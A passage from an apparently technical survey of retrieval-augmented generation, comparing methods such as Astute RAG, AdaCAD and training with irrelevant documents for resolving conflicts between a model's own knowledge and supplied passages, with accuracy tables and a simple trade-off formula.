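A system can also let the model draw answers from both its own knowledge and the retrieved passages, then choose among them. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps. The model first writes a short passage from its own knowledge, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then groups this passage and the retrieved ones according to which agree, and discards any that are irrelevant. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups seem, and picks one answer.

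In one case, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the model wrote named Zachary Levi, one retrieved page fell into the same group, and four others named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee. The next table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on about a thousand questions, with ten passages from a Google search for each.

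| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| Overall | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |

Ordinary retrieval barely changed Claude's overall accuracy because it spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. On 19.2% of the questions, exactly one of Claude's two answers was right. The answer with retrieval was the right one in 52.6% of these cases, so retrieval corrected 10.1% of all answers and spoiled 9.1%. Always choosing the right answer in these conflicts would have added the 10.1% to the 54.5% Claude scored without retrieval, for a total of 64.6%. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts, which alone would give a score of about 60.8%. It also correctly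 answered some questions that Claude had got wrong both with and without retrieval.

Later methods vary the final step. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without the passages, and follows the passages when the answers differ. This fixed rule would have been right in only 52.6% of Claude's conflicts.

Comparing the answers works only if the supplied context hasn't influenced the model's own answer. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) elicits that answer with the passages already in the prompt, and acknowledges that it is not context-free. That influence can be large. When Pham Van and Tran gave Qwen3.5-35B a false context for questions it had answered correctly alone, it answered only 8.2% correctly, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When the model first wrote notes on which supplied facts it could confirm or contradict, the figure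 rose to 67.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, notes raised it from 12.0% to only 32.2%.

### Why a fixed preference fails

Pham Van and Tran go further and argue that no fixed preference between a model and its context can work everywhere. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that are right. If a method scores $S(1)$ on right contexts and $S(0)$ on wrong ones, its overall score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

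The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. The expected score is linear in $\pi$, the fraction of contexts that are right. Several methods that follow the context scored about 70 with right contexts and −65 with wrong ones, while Qwen without any context scored about −1 throughout. Following the context therefore gives a score of 56.5 when 90% of contexts are right and −31 when 25% are right. It beats ignoring the context only if at least 48% of contexts are right, so a designer who doesn't know $\pi$ can't tell which rule is better.

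A system can't tell whether to trust a context from how strongly it conflicts with the model's own answer, because the conflict doesn't show which of them is wrong. AdaCAD measures how much the context changes the model's predictions, and pushes the answer further towards the context when the change is large. With false contexts, it pushed about as hard when Llama's own answer was right (an average weight of 0.375) as when it was wrong (0.367). On questions that Llama answered correctly on its own, a false context produced a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% with an ordinary prompt, which more often led the model to abstain. With correct contexts, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method.

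Pham Van and Tran built a system that keeps both answers and takes $\pi$ as a setting. It collects the model's notes six times and gives more weight to facts that recur. A small trained program then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. Its training data had right contexts 25% of the time, so for a setting with a different share, the system shifts the log-odds of any answer that comes from the context:

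$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \log\frac{0.25}{0.75}$$

If the program gives such an answer a 60% chance, its odds are 1.5 to 1. Where 75% of contexts are right, the odds rise to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. Where 10% are right, they fall to 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%. The system gives its most probable answer if its probability is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

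On the researchers' own benchmark, where a quarter of the contexts were correct, this system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best rival. Astute RAG scored 21.7, slightly below an ordinary prompt, probably because the benchmark supplies a small set of linked facts instead of ten web passages, which left it little to compare. The researchers also set $\pi$ to its true value, which gave the new system information that its rivals lacked.

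The advantage was less reliable on outside data. In one test, 89% of the documents contained an altered fact. The system beat most of its rivals but only tied with Astute RAG when both used Qwen. With Llama it scored −29.1, while a method that largely ignored the documents and often abstained scored −9.5. On these documents, the program that estimates probabilities gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

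In another test, on housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time. The new system scored 2.0, while an ordinary prompt that simply used the supplied text scored 11.4. Rejecting a wrong input only replaces its answer with the model's own, so it helps only as far as the model's own answer is good. The search filter described earlier had the same limit, since it helped mainly on questions the model could answer without searching. On questions the model can't answer alone, abstaining only avoids a wrong answer.

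### In training: examples with useless documents

Training can change how a model treats its inputs without adding a step when the model is used. Yandex describes an example in its report on the open model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). To teach the model to handle long inputs, Yandex trained it on many questions whose answers were in the supplied documents. The model then relied too much on documents, even useless ones.

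Yandex tested a model on the same factual questions with and without related documents that lacked the answer. The documents caused a relative drop in score of 30% to 40%. After Yandex added questions with irrelevant documents to the training data, the relative drop fell to 10%. For example, a model that scores 70% without documents would score between 42% and 49% with them before the added training, and 63% after it.

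Each prompt began with four solved examples, and in the version with documents, the documents for those examples did contain the answers. This made the test harsh, because the examples may have encouraged the model to look for the final answer in the documents too. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model learning not to follow that pattern.

It is harder to tell whether such training makes a model ignore useful documents. AliceAI's final version did well on tests of long inputs. It scored 74.1% on questions about financial documents, level with the best of the five rival models. It clearly still uses documents, but this score doesn't isolate the effect of the added examples. A direct test would compare the model before and after the change on questions it can't answer without the document.

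*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports larger gains from rewarding a model for using its own knowledge when the context is wrong. On three sets of questions that Qwen2.5-7B could answer alone, false contexts cut its accuracy to between 20% and 32%. The training raised this to between 66% and 90%, while ordinary reward training with retrieved passages reached 47% to 63%. The paper also reports stable accuracy with correct contexts, but ignoring a correct passage doesn't lower accuracy on questions that the model can already answer. It would lower accuracy on questions for which the model needs the passage.

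Other experiments did find drawbacks. The hard-distractor training by Amiraz and colleagues sometimes lowered accuracy when a passage contained the answer, and the vision-language model that Deng and colleagues trained to resist false text made less use of true text. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 3 to answer "I don't know" in some cases, which could make it abstain more and give fewer correct answers. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) tries to keep a model from always favoring one source by training it to choose between sources when the context may be correct, wrong, contradictory or irrelevant. The proportions of these cases still matter, because the model learns from them how often to expect a bad input.

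### Resisting wrong inputs and using right ones

All of these methods can make two mistakes: accepting a wrong input or rejecting a right one. Let $\pi$ again be the share of right inputs, $d$ the share of wrong inputs that a method rejects, and $f$ the share of right inputs that it rejects by mistake. The model's accuracy is $r$ when it uses a right input, $w$ when it uses a wrong one, and $m$ when it answers alone. Compared with accepting everything, the method changes accuracy by

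$$\underbrace{(1-\pi)\,d\,(m-w)}_{\text{gain from rejecting wrong inputs}} \;-\; \underbrace{\pi f\,(r-m)}_{\text{loss from rejecting right ones}}$$

Suppose 80% of inputs are correct, and a method rejects 70% of the wrong inputs and 10% of the correct ones. Suppose also that the model's accuracy is 95% with a correct input and 10% with a wrong one.

| Model's accuracy alone | Gain | Loss | Net change |
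|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.8 points | 1.2 points | +8.6 points |
| 30% | 2.8 points | 5.2 points | −2.4 points |

The same method helps the model that knows most of the answers but harms the other. It raises accuracy only when the model alone is right more than about 41% of the time. If 95% of inputs are right, that threshold rises to about 72%, because there are fewer wrong inputs to reject and more right ones to reject by mistake.
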